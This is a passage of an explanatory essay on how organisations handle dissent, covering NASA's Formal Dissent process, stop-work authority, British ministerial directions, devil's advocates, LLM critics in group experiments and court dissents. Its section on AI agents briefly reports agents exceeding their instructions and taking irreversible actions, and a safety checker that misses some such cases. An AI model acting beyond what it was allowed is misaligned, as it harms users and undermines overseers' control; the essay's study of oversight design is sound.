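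The decision is usually on hold during this process. Managers may still proceed if they acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for acting on a decision that an appeal could reverse. POGO notes that this exception prevents a minor complaint from obstructing an entire programme. The exception also matters because the process can be slow: two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months.

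When safety is at stake, the handbook requires agreement from the relevant technical authorities as well as the programme manager's acceptance. These authorities are engineering, safety and medical officials funded independently of the programme. If the decision endangers people, such as astronauts, they or their representatives must also formally agree to take the risk.

In 2020 NASA began letting the director of a NASA centre request an expedited hearing. The agency rejected a proposal to let each centre settle dissents itself, because this would have removed the right of appeal. It also told each centre to keep a list of its Formal Dissents and their status. Those lists could show how often managers proceed despite an objection, but NASA doesn't regularly publish them.

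### Starliner and Artemis II

In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should return in the same capsule. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts stayed on the station for more than eight months and came home on another spacecraft.

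NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, found serious problems in how the agency handled the disagreement. According to a passage quoted by Roberto (2026), managers at NASA and Boeing consistently signalled they were ready to undock, which many colleagues saw as premature. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* adds that overlapping roles left it unclear who had authority to decide. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes people berating safety engineers and ignoring dissenting views.

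The dispute was partly about what NASA should assume until it knew whether Starliner was safe. Precourt, a member of NASA's outside safety panel, said that other parts of the agency did not agree with the programme's position, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. He contrasted treating Starliner as safe for the return with treating it as "no-go" until engineers could ensure that the failures wouldn't recur. Under the second approach, another vehicle would have been the main plan from the start, and Starliner's supporters would have had to show that it was safe, instead of objectors having to prove that it was dangerous.

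The objectors got the outcome they wanted, whether or not anyone filed a Formal Dissent. But a formal process is less useful if people have to put up with abuse to reach it, or can't tell whose decision they are contesting.

NASA invited dissent more openly before Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. At the readiness review on March 12, 2026, which the four astronauts joined remotely, Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya asked whether anyone had concerns or disagreed. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that they left "a little bit of quiet time" and nobody dissented (KWBU, *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April*, 2026).

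The heat shield on the Orion capsule came back damaged from an uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA decided to keep the design for Artemis II and change the flight path. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that outside experts and former astronauts disputed this decision. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, called the shield "a deviant heat shield" in an interview reported by KEYT, but he believed that NASA understood the problem.

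In January 2026 the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, looked at the decision again. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that he expressed full confidence in the heat shield after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts. But a critic who attended writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. If so, the critics could learn the reasons for the decision but had little chance of changing it.

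The silence in March is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Some people may have changed their minds after seeing the analysis. Others may have taken NASA's second option, disagreeing but supporting the decision. It is also awkward to object for the first time at a final review, when the launch date is set and the whole leadership is listening.

### Stop-work authority

NASA's dissenters ask managers to keep a decision on hold, whereas workers with stop-work authority can stop work themselves. The US regulation for offshore oil and gas, in force since 2013, requires operators to give this authority to everyone on a facility, including contractors. Anyone who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm may stop the job or decline a task without fear of reprisal. Those told to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority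 on the facility determines that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

The worker can stop the job without first convincing anyone. But this applies only to imminent danger, and someone else decides when work resumes. These limits reduce the damage from a mistaken objection.

Workers don't always use their authority to stop work. In August 2012 a pipe began leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and workers started removing its insulation to find the source. An investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board found that some of those present felt unsafe and some recommended shutting the unit down. They left the decision to the managers at the scene, and nobody formally invoked stop-work authority. The pipe ruptured and a cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped. Around 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical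 treatment.

The board also reported that Chevron's own surveys showed employees becoming less willing to stop work between 2008 and 2010. It suggested several reasons such programmes fail, including reluctance to delay the job, fear of reprisal and the belief that someone more senior should decide. In March 2010, Lloyd's Register surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig for the rig's owner, a month before the rig exploded. The New York Times later reported that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal.

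This evidence overrepresents failures, because a job that someone stops in time rarely leads to an accident investigation. Still, the Richmond case shows that people may hand a decision back to their managers even when they have the power to make it themselves. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had no formal authority to halt the treatment, but he refused to give the fluids.

### Ministerial directions

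In British government departments, the most senior official is usually also the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, requires spending to be within the department's legal powers, meet standards of proper conduct, offer value for money and be feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails any of these four tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction.

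The official writes a letter explaining the objection, and the minister replies with the direction. The official must then carry it out, but the minister becomes responsible for the decision. Copies of the letters go to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally alerts Parliament's spending committee. The department also publishes the letters unless there is a good reason to keep them confidential, in some cases only temporarily.

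In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in August, days after receiving the money. The published letters showed who had objected and who had overruled him.

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He objected that there wasn't enough evidence of a deterrent effect to conclude that the plan was good value, though he did not say it would fail. Home Secretary Priti Patel ordered the department to proceed. The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in 2023, and a new government cancelled it in 2024. The new home secretary, Yvette Cooper, said it had cost £700 million and that only four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

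Ministers give few directions in most years. They gave more than usual shortly before the 2010 election, and more still in 2020, when departments had to approve pandemic spending before they could assess it properly. One 2020 direction covered Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals. Jim Harra, the head of the tax authority, saw a policy rationale for that summer's measures but couldn't establish that they were good value. A year with many directions may therefore reflect an emergency more than bad relations between ministers and officials.

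The count of directions also leaves out ministers who backed down. A minister may drop or improve a weak proposal when the official threatens to ask for a direction, because the minister would have to sign it and it would be public. The count therefore covers only the cases where ministers were willing to overrule an objection on the record.

An organisation could use the same arrangement when a manager wants to keep an AI system running despite an overseer's objection. The overseer would state the objection, and the manager would sign an order to continue, taking responsibility for the result. The manager could not later blame the overseer for a bad decision, though the arrangement wouldn't prevent one.

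### Approving, interrupting and undoing an agent's actions

A written order takes too long when an AI agent is acting every few seconds. Users have three faster controls. An approval prompt holds one action until the user accepts or refuses it. An interruption stops the agent while it is working. Rollback returns files or settings to an earlier state.

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 article about a new "auto mode" for Claude Code, its agent for writing software, that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out, someone would have to check how many of the approved actions were harmful.

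An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how users' habits changed with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, but the figure rose to more than 40 percent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

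Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but those users may also have been doing different work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some did so because the agent was slow, so not every interruption is a challenge.

The more often an agent asks for approval, the less effective each request is as a check, because people have limited attention. A developer who can spend ten minutes a day checking requests has a minute for each if there are ten, but only three seconds for each if there are 200, which is barely enough to read a command. The developer also learns that the answer is nearly always yes, and may start approving requests before reading them.

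Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how primary care clinicians responded to automated reminders in patients' electronic records. Clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one in a visit. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may be harder to treat, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

One remedy is to ask users only about actions that seem risky. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic reported that this checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but missed 17 percent of a small set of real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. Users may be more attentive to prompts when there are fewer of them, but they see no prompt for the actions the checker misses.

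Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching and the agent hasn't already finished. Rollback can restore an edited file but can't recall an email or a payment. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. They argue that a responsible director or public official could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

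### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these controls compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use it and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

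When a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay.

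The authority requirement matters for someone in Hart's position because a hospital couldn't satisfy Article 26 by naming a nurse as the overseer of a high-risk system and then forbidding the nurse to depart from its alerts. But neither article specifies what should happen when someone without that authority objects, and neither requires a hold while a manager considers the objection.

Deployers may also struggle to use the powers they have. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a provider may build a recruitment system on another company's model, whose workings it can't fully inspect. The resulting information gaps can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system meaningfully.

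A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold prevents harm only if the objection is right and the review confirms it. The organisation should therefore hold a decision when

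e × r × H > D

where e is the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the chance that the review will catch the error, H is the extra harm from acting first and finding out later, and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a company's AI agent is about to clear out 5,000 customer accounts it has classified as inactive. An overseer objects that some are still in use. The objection has a 10 percent chance of being right, and a one-day review would catch the error 90 percent of the time. Waiting a day costs $300. If the agent only archives the accounts, restoring them would cost $200, including the inconvenience to customers. If it deletes them permanently, a mistake would cost $100,000.

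| Action | Expected harm prevented by a hold | Cost of delay | Hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the accounts | 10% × 90% × $200 = $18 | $300 | No |
| Delete the accounts | 10% × 90% × $100,000 = $9,000 | $300 | Yes |

Holding up archiving isn't worthwhile even if the overseer is certain to be right, because waiting costs more than undoing the mistake. The company should let the agent continue and review the objection afterwards. For deletion, a hold is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about one in 300, so an overseer with only a vague doubt should be able to stop the deletion.

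Sometimes waiting also does irreversible harm. Sepsis can kill quickly, so delaying treatment while the staff in Nevada argued about fluids could have been as dangerous as giving the fluids. The physician avoided this problem by ordering a different treatment. NASA similarly had another spacecraft that could bring the Starliner crew home. A safe alternative lowers D, so an organisation should look for one before it needs a hold.

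The estimates can be biased. A manager with a deadline may exaggerate the harm from delay, and an overseer who dislikes the system may exaggerate the chance of error. Where possible, someone with no stake in the schedule should make the estimate. A hold should also have a time limit, so that an overseer can't block a decision indefinitely by filing repeated objections. A manager who goes ahead with an irreversible action before the review ends should have to sign for it, as a British minister does.

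Nobody can make these estimates for every step an agent takes, so the company has to apply the rule to types of action in advance. It could let the agent archive accounts freely but require approval for every deletion. This might require few approvals. In a study of agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions they took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. The company would still need to watch for reversible actions that become harmful in bulk, such as archiving every customer's account at once.

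## Appointing someone to argue the other side

An organisation that receives too few objections can appoint a devil's advocate, whose job includes objecting. Colleagues have less reason to see that person's objections as disloyal. The group also hears the opposing case even if everyone agrees or the doubters are afraid to speak.

The Catholic Church, which created the office of devil's advocate, abolished its traditional form in 1983 when it simplified the process for declaring saints. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church later asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. Hitchens believed what he was arguing. The Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that his argument still led to closer scrutiny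 of the evidence.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli leaders had kept believing Egypt would never start a war it couldn't win, despite intelligence that contradicted this. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a devil's advocate unit, and the army set one up, according to *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The unit, called Ipcha Mistabra, questions the army's assessments and the assumptions behind them. The article says it has since shrunk to "only a handful of staff".

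By 2023 many Israeli officials had come to believe that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want another war. They had some grounds for this, since Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, most recently in May 2023 (Michel Wyss, CTC Sentinel, 2024).

The head of the unit disputed this belief four times that September. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the dates, based on a television report about a letter the officer wrote on December 3. He sent out papers on September 21 and 26, spoke at military intelligence's annual assessment session on September 26, and made the argument again the next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence. According to the letter, both papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the political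 leadership.

On October 7, Hamas-led militants killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages.

Later reports make the warnings sound more specific than they were. In the letter, the officer says he argued that Hamas would soon launch a "confrontation" because it saw its rival, the Palestinian Authority, recovering and Israel moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. The Cipher Brief writes that he predicted an "attack". Israel had fought limited conflicts in Gaza in 2014, 2021, 2022 and May 2023, so a reader could have taken "confrontation" to mean another exchange of rockets and air strikes. The published passages don't mention a mass invasion or give a date, place or method. The officer wrote the letter two months after the attack, so the September papers would be better evidence of what he predicted.

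The Cipher Brief says senior officials ignored both papers, but doesn't say who read the papers or how the officials reached their view. The published parts of the letter don't mention a reply.

### What the inquiries found

The army released part of its own investigation in February 2025. An English summary described in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) blames a decades-old misunderstanding of Hamas that led senior officers to underestimate the group. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists another finding, that the army's estimates lacked critical internal review. Yet the army had a unit whose job was to provide that review. The unit may have been too weak to do so, or the people who settled the estimates may not have had to consider its work.

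A committee under Sami Turgeman, a reserve general, then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations, according to Israel National News. The army published the main findings in November 2025. *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) reports that the findings list six primary causes, with intelligence failures among the most important. The investigations were internal, and as of March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was refusing to allow a state commission of inquiry, which he said would be biased (Michigan Public, 2025).

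*The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reconstructs the final hours before the attack from interviews and unpublished investigation material. During the night, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas fighters had activated SIM cards it was secretly monitoring. At 3:30 a.m. the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, held a call with senior commanders. The general in charge of the south told him everyone agreed that an attack in the coming hours was very unlikely. Halevi had doubts and had written "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page, but he was thinking of a landing by sea or a raid through one known tunnel.

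Ilnai doesn't mention anyone on the call whose job was to argue that a large attack was coming. The unit had challenged the general assumption about Hamas two weeks earlier, but the commanders had to interpret particular signs within hours. An appointed critic can't help with a decision like that unless someone includes them.

Even a persuasive critic might not have changed the outcome. Commanders kept their preparations quiet partly because visible troop movements could have revealed to Hamas that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards.

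### Why the warnings may have failed

The unit was small, but its head still reached the country's leaders. Its size may have limited the evidence he could offer, since a few people can't study every threat in depth. The letter's argument is about regional politics, and the detailed evidence of an attack was elsewhere. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes an email that Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. V warned that Hamas had practised a known invasion plan and was determined to carry it out.

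The unit's warning and V's both fit a paradox that Wyss cites from the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl. General warnings are easy to get but rarely lead to action because they are too vague, while specific ones are more useful but much harder to get. The unit's account of why Hamas might act and V's evidence of how it would do so might have been more convincing together than either was alone.

Low rank better explains why other warnings were ignored. The Cipher Brief describes a soldier who watched the border and was threatened with a court martial if she kept talking about a Hamas attack. The head of the unit could put his case directly to the head of military intelligence. People heard his argument, though his rank may have affected how much weight they gave it.

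Habituation is plausible because people learn little from an objection they know will always come. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 assessments are wrong. An advocate who objects to all 100 is right 10 percent of the time, so leaders learn nothing from the objection itself. Now suppose a sincere analyst objects to 6 of the 10 wrong assessments and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The analyst is right in 6 cases out of 15, or 40 percent. Leaders should become much more worried when the analyst objects, even before they look at the argument. When the advocate objects, they have to judge the argument itself, which busy people may not do.

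To find out whether this happened in Israel, someone would need to know how often the unit had raised false alarms. If it objected only when it found a strong opposing case, its objections would have carried more information than those of the advocate in the example.

The recipients did not have to reply, which may also have mattered. If they had been required to answer in writing, they would have had to explain why they thought Hamas was deterred and what evidence would change their minds. The SIM cards might then have counted against a position they had already put in writing. But a required reply can be empty, as many users of the State Department's Dissent Channel found.

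Sincere dissent didn't prevent the attack either, so the failure can't be explained simply by saying that the head of the unit was playing a role. V believed the warning, had specific evidence and sent it to senior officers. The Cipher Brief reports that someone told a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, possibly V, that such a scenario was "imaginary".

One disaster also doesn't show that the unit was useless. If it had persuaded the army to correct a mistaken assessment in an earlier year, an attack might have failed, and few people outside the army would have heard about it. A fair test would cover every assessment the unit disputed over, say, 20 years. Researchers would record who was right, whether the army changed its assessment, and how many false alarms the unit raised. In a stronger test, the unit would review a random selection of assessments, and researchers would compare their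 accuracy with that of the rest.

Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American intelligence agencies strongly encourage techniques for challenging analysts' assumptions but don't systematically evaluate whether they work. The researchers suggest running controlled experiments under realistic conditions and checking whether reports that use the techniques score better for quality.

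### Experiments with appointed critics

Laboratory studies provide the comparisons that the Israeli case lacks. Many test both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the original plan and also proposes a rival one. They usually compare these methods with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges.

Charles Schwenk combined the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reported that, in past research, groups did better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with an expert's unchallenged advice. In the paper's own experiment, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a business problem and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert's advice.

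*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the previous fifty years, including Schwenk's meta-analysis. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy. Case studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry, but managers who choose to try a technique may differ from those who don't. Fjermestad points out that the experiments left out leadership. Students in a laboratory don't usually have a boss who has already announced a decision.

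Nemeth's experiments used a more demanding comparison, between an appointed critic and a sincere one. In the first, participants who favoured a low award in a personal injury case discussed the amount by computer. Each believed they were in a group of four, but the researchers had written the other three members' messages in advance. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member used the same set of arguments for a high award, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

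Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position. Nemeth concludes that role-played opposition can lead people to convince themselves they were right. But she reports a comparison with sincere dissent. To show that a devil's advocate makes a group more stubborn than it would otherwise have been, a study would need to include groups where nobody dissented.

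The second experiment, published by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers in 2001, tested whether it helps if the group knows what the advocate believes. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted arguments about a management problem in every group. The accomplice appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it.

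Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. Even the advocate who was known to believe the argument didn't produce this benefit. Habituation and doubts about sincerity don't easily explain that result, because the group had the same information about this advocate's beliefs as about the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people respond to the courage of someone who chooses to disagree, and that they engage less with a person playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. She measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether they reached a correct decision.

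Most people in real organisations also know more about their colleagues than these participants did. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They found out which option each person preferred, then formed groups of three that either agreed or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and others didn't. They measured how much each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making groups less confident.

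In a later experiment, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that members could solve only by combining facts each held separately. They found that differences in members' initial preferences helped groups make better decisions.

Most of the evidence for devil's advocates compares them with no challenge, while the evidence against them compares them with sincere dissenters, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. An organisation that already has sincere dissenters should protect them and include them in its discussions. If it has none, or they are too frightened to speak, an appointed critic is probably better than silence. One reason comes from Nemeth herself, who says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority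 gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free others to speak. An appointed critic might do this for a nervous colleague, although her point is about dissent in general.

### Language models as critics

A language model can object to every decision at little cost, and it has no career to damage by doing so. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a language model in this role. The researchers asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from RiskComp, a statistical model deliberately trained on biased data that included no Black defendants with few prior crimes. RiskComp was right for only 37.5 percent of those defendants, compared with 62.5 percent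 of the defendants used in most of the tasks.

Some groups also had a critic based on GPT-3.5. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's opinion, and either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no critic. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and only just met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, one could plausibly meet it by chance.

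None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, the effect an overseer would most want. People who worked with the most successful critic rated their own performance lowest, though their groups were the most accurate. An organisation that chose its critic by user satisfaction might therefore reject the one that helped most.

Later studies used better models but mostly addressed different questions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, and the instructions steered the junior towards a different choice from the seniors'. After every eight messages, GPT-4o posted a counterargument. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0.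 Their sense that they could safely disagree rose only slightly, possibly by chance.

The follow-up, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), tested a way for an AI to pass on a person's objection. Some of the 96 participants could send a private message to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted its own counterarguments, so the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior. This hid the source of an objection, much as a surrogate does for anonymous filers at the NRC, but the juniors' psychological safety still fell to 3.2, from 4.3 without the AI. The seniors dismissed ideas that juniors had sent through the AI, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors watched this happen, and one said that it was intimidating.

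When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. But this doesn't independently confirm the 2025 result. The juniors' safety scores under that arrangement have the same average and spread in both papers, so the 2026 study probably includes the 2025 groups. Across the 2026 study, groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether the AI improved the decisions.

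The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring problem in which each member knew facts about the candidates that the others didn't. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without being given those facts or the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Of the groups with GPT-5, 52 (57 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (33 percent). It made no difference whether GPT-5 wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

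That is a large improvement, but nobody can tell how much came from the devil's advocacy. Nearly every participant also received a summary. When GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. The prompts and summaries could have caused this increase without any counterarguments. Córdova and colleagues would have to give some groups only the counterarguments to separate the effects.

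None of the later experiments repeats Chiang's test of an AI that argues against another AI's recommendation. A newer model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5, but a persuasive critic can also talk people out of a correct answer.

### Whether the critic shares the system's blind spots

A critic helps only with errors it can see. The share of decisions in which an error gets past both the system and the critic is

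(chance that the system is wrong) × (chance that the critic misses the error, given that the system made it)

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a critic catches 80 percent of those errors, 20 remain. But a critic trained on similar data may accept the same wrong answers. If it catches only 20 percent, 80 errors remain, and the organisation may be more confident in those 80 decisions than before because they have survived a challenge.

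Chiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how serious this problem is. Their critic was a language model and RiskComp was a much simpler statistical model trained on criminal records, so there was little reason to expect the two to make the same mistakes. An organisation that uses one language model to criticise another can't assume that their mistakes will differ. Buying the critic from a different developer may help, but the two models may still have learned from much of the same text.

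The organisation can measure the overlap by collecting errors that people found in other ways, such as through complaints or by checking a random sample of decisions against the original records. It can run the critic on those cases and count how many of the errors it catches. Errors planted by staff are less useful because a critic might easily spot a mistake that a person invented but miss the kind the system makes.

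The critic should also review some correct decisions, because one that objects to everything would catch every error without helping overseers identify which decisions are wrong. If it objects to 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 90 of the 900 correct ones, 47 percent of its objections are right, compared with 10 percent if it objects to all 1,000 decisions. An organisation could therefore tell the critic to object only when it finds a specific problem, and have a separate critic always argue the other side on the few decisions important enough for a full debate.

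## Recording minority opinions

An organisation can keep an objection on record after overruling it. In theory, a majority that expects a written dissent will reason more carefully, later decision makers can return to the losing argument, and everyone can see who was responsible for the decision. Appeals courts provide a test of the first claim, central banks a test of the second, and the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq a test of the third.

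### How a possible dissenter affects a court

Most US federal appeals go before a panel of three judges, and two votes decide the case. The third judge can't block the decision but can publish a dissent accusing the other two of ignoring the law. Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, tested whether having a potential dissenter on the panel changes how the majority decides.

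They studied how the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied *Chevron* in decisions from 1991 to 1995. This 1984 Supreme Court ruling, which the Court overturned in 2024, required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The researchers classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and classified agency policies as liberal or conservative by who challenged them. They could then identify cases where following *Chevron* meant upholding a policy that the majority probably disliked. The table shows how often panels accepted the agency's interpretation.

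| Panel | *Chevron* suited the majority's politics | *Chevron* went against the majority's politics |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from the same party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Two judges from one party, one from the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

When the *Chevron* doctrine was inconvenient, panels with one judge from the other party followed it almost twice as often as unified panels. The difference is statistically significant, but with only 21 cases in the unified group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percentage points. *Chevron* also let judges reject an interpretation that contradicted the law's plain meaning, so not every refusal to defer violated the doctrine.

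The majority might fear that a dissent would lead a higher court to reverse its decision. Cross and Tiller doubt this, because the Supreme Court reviews few cases. They also note that the Court had a Republican majority at the time, yet Republican panels often upheld liberal policies. They think it more likely that the third judge makes colleagues notice when they are rationalising.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, favour a less flattering explanation, that judges give way to a colleague who cares more about the case to avoid ill will and extra work. The dispute continued in Linkous and Tiller's *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, which defends the idea that the third judge works as a whistleblower after Kim had rejected it. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the possibility of dissent gives influence to the most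 determined judge, who may not have the best argument.

### What dissenting costs and achieves

Epstein and colleagues found dissents in 62 percent of Supreme Court cases but only 2.6 percent of federal appeals. In a sample of published appeals court opinions, which tend to concern harder cases, the dissent rate was 7.8 percent.

A low dissent rate can hide a lot of disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, a court has five judges appointed by Republicans and seven by Democrats. They are randomly assigned to panels of three. A judge outnumbered by two from the other party disagrees with them 40 percent of the time, but dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements. Because judges are not always outnumbered, dissents make up just 2.6 percent of all votes.

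Dissents take time to write and make work for colleagues. In a sample of 1,025 published appeals court opinions, the majority's opinion averaged 4,733 words when a judge dissented and 3,354 when none did. Difficult cases might produce both long opinions and dissents, but the gap was still about 1,380 words after the researchers allowed for the court's caseload, the subject and whether the court reversed the earlier decision.

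Judges dissented less in courts with heavier caseloads and in those with fewer members, where the same people sit together more often. A 10 percent heavier caseload was associated with about 7 percent fewer dissents. After Congress split the large Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from 3.6 to 1.7 percent. Rising caseloads explained this fall better than the change in size, although Epstein and colleagues had expected smaller courts to discourage dissent. Judges there may therefore have withheld dissents more for lack of time than to stay on good terms with colleagues.

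Later judges seldom cite dissents. Judges in the same circuit cited the majority opinions in these cases an average of 13.2 times and the dissents 0.14 times, and they never cited 72 of the 80 dissents. In Supreme Court cases with a single dissent, the Court later cited the majority opinion an average of 7.8 times and the dissent 0.24 times.

Citation counts understate what dissenters achieve. A later court can adopt an argument without citing it, and if a judge persuades the majority before publication, there is no dissent to cite. Epstein and colleagues suggest that published dissents are mostly those whose authors couldn't show that the majority had made a mistake.

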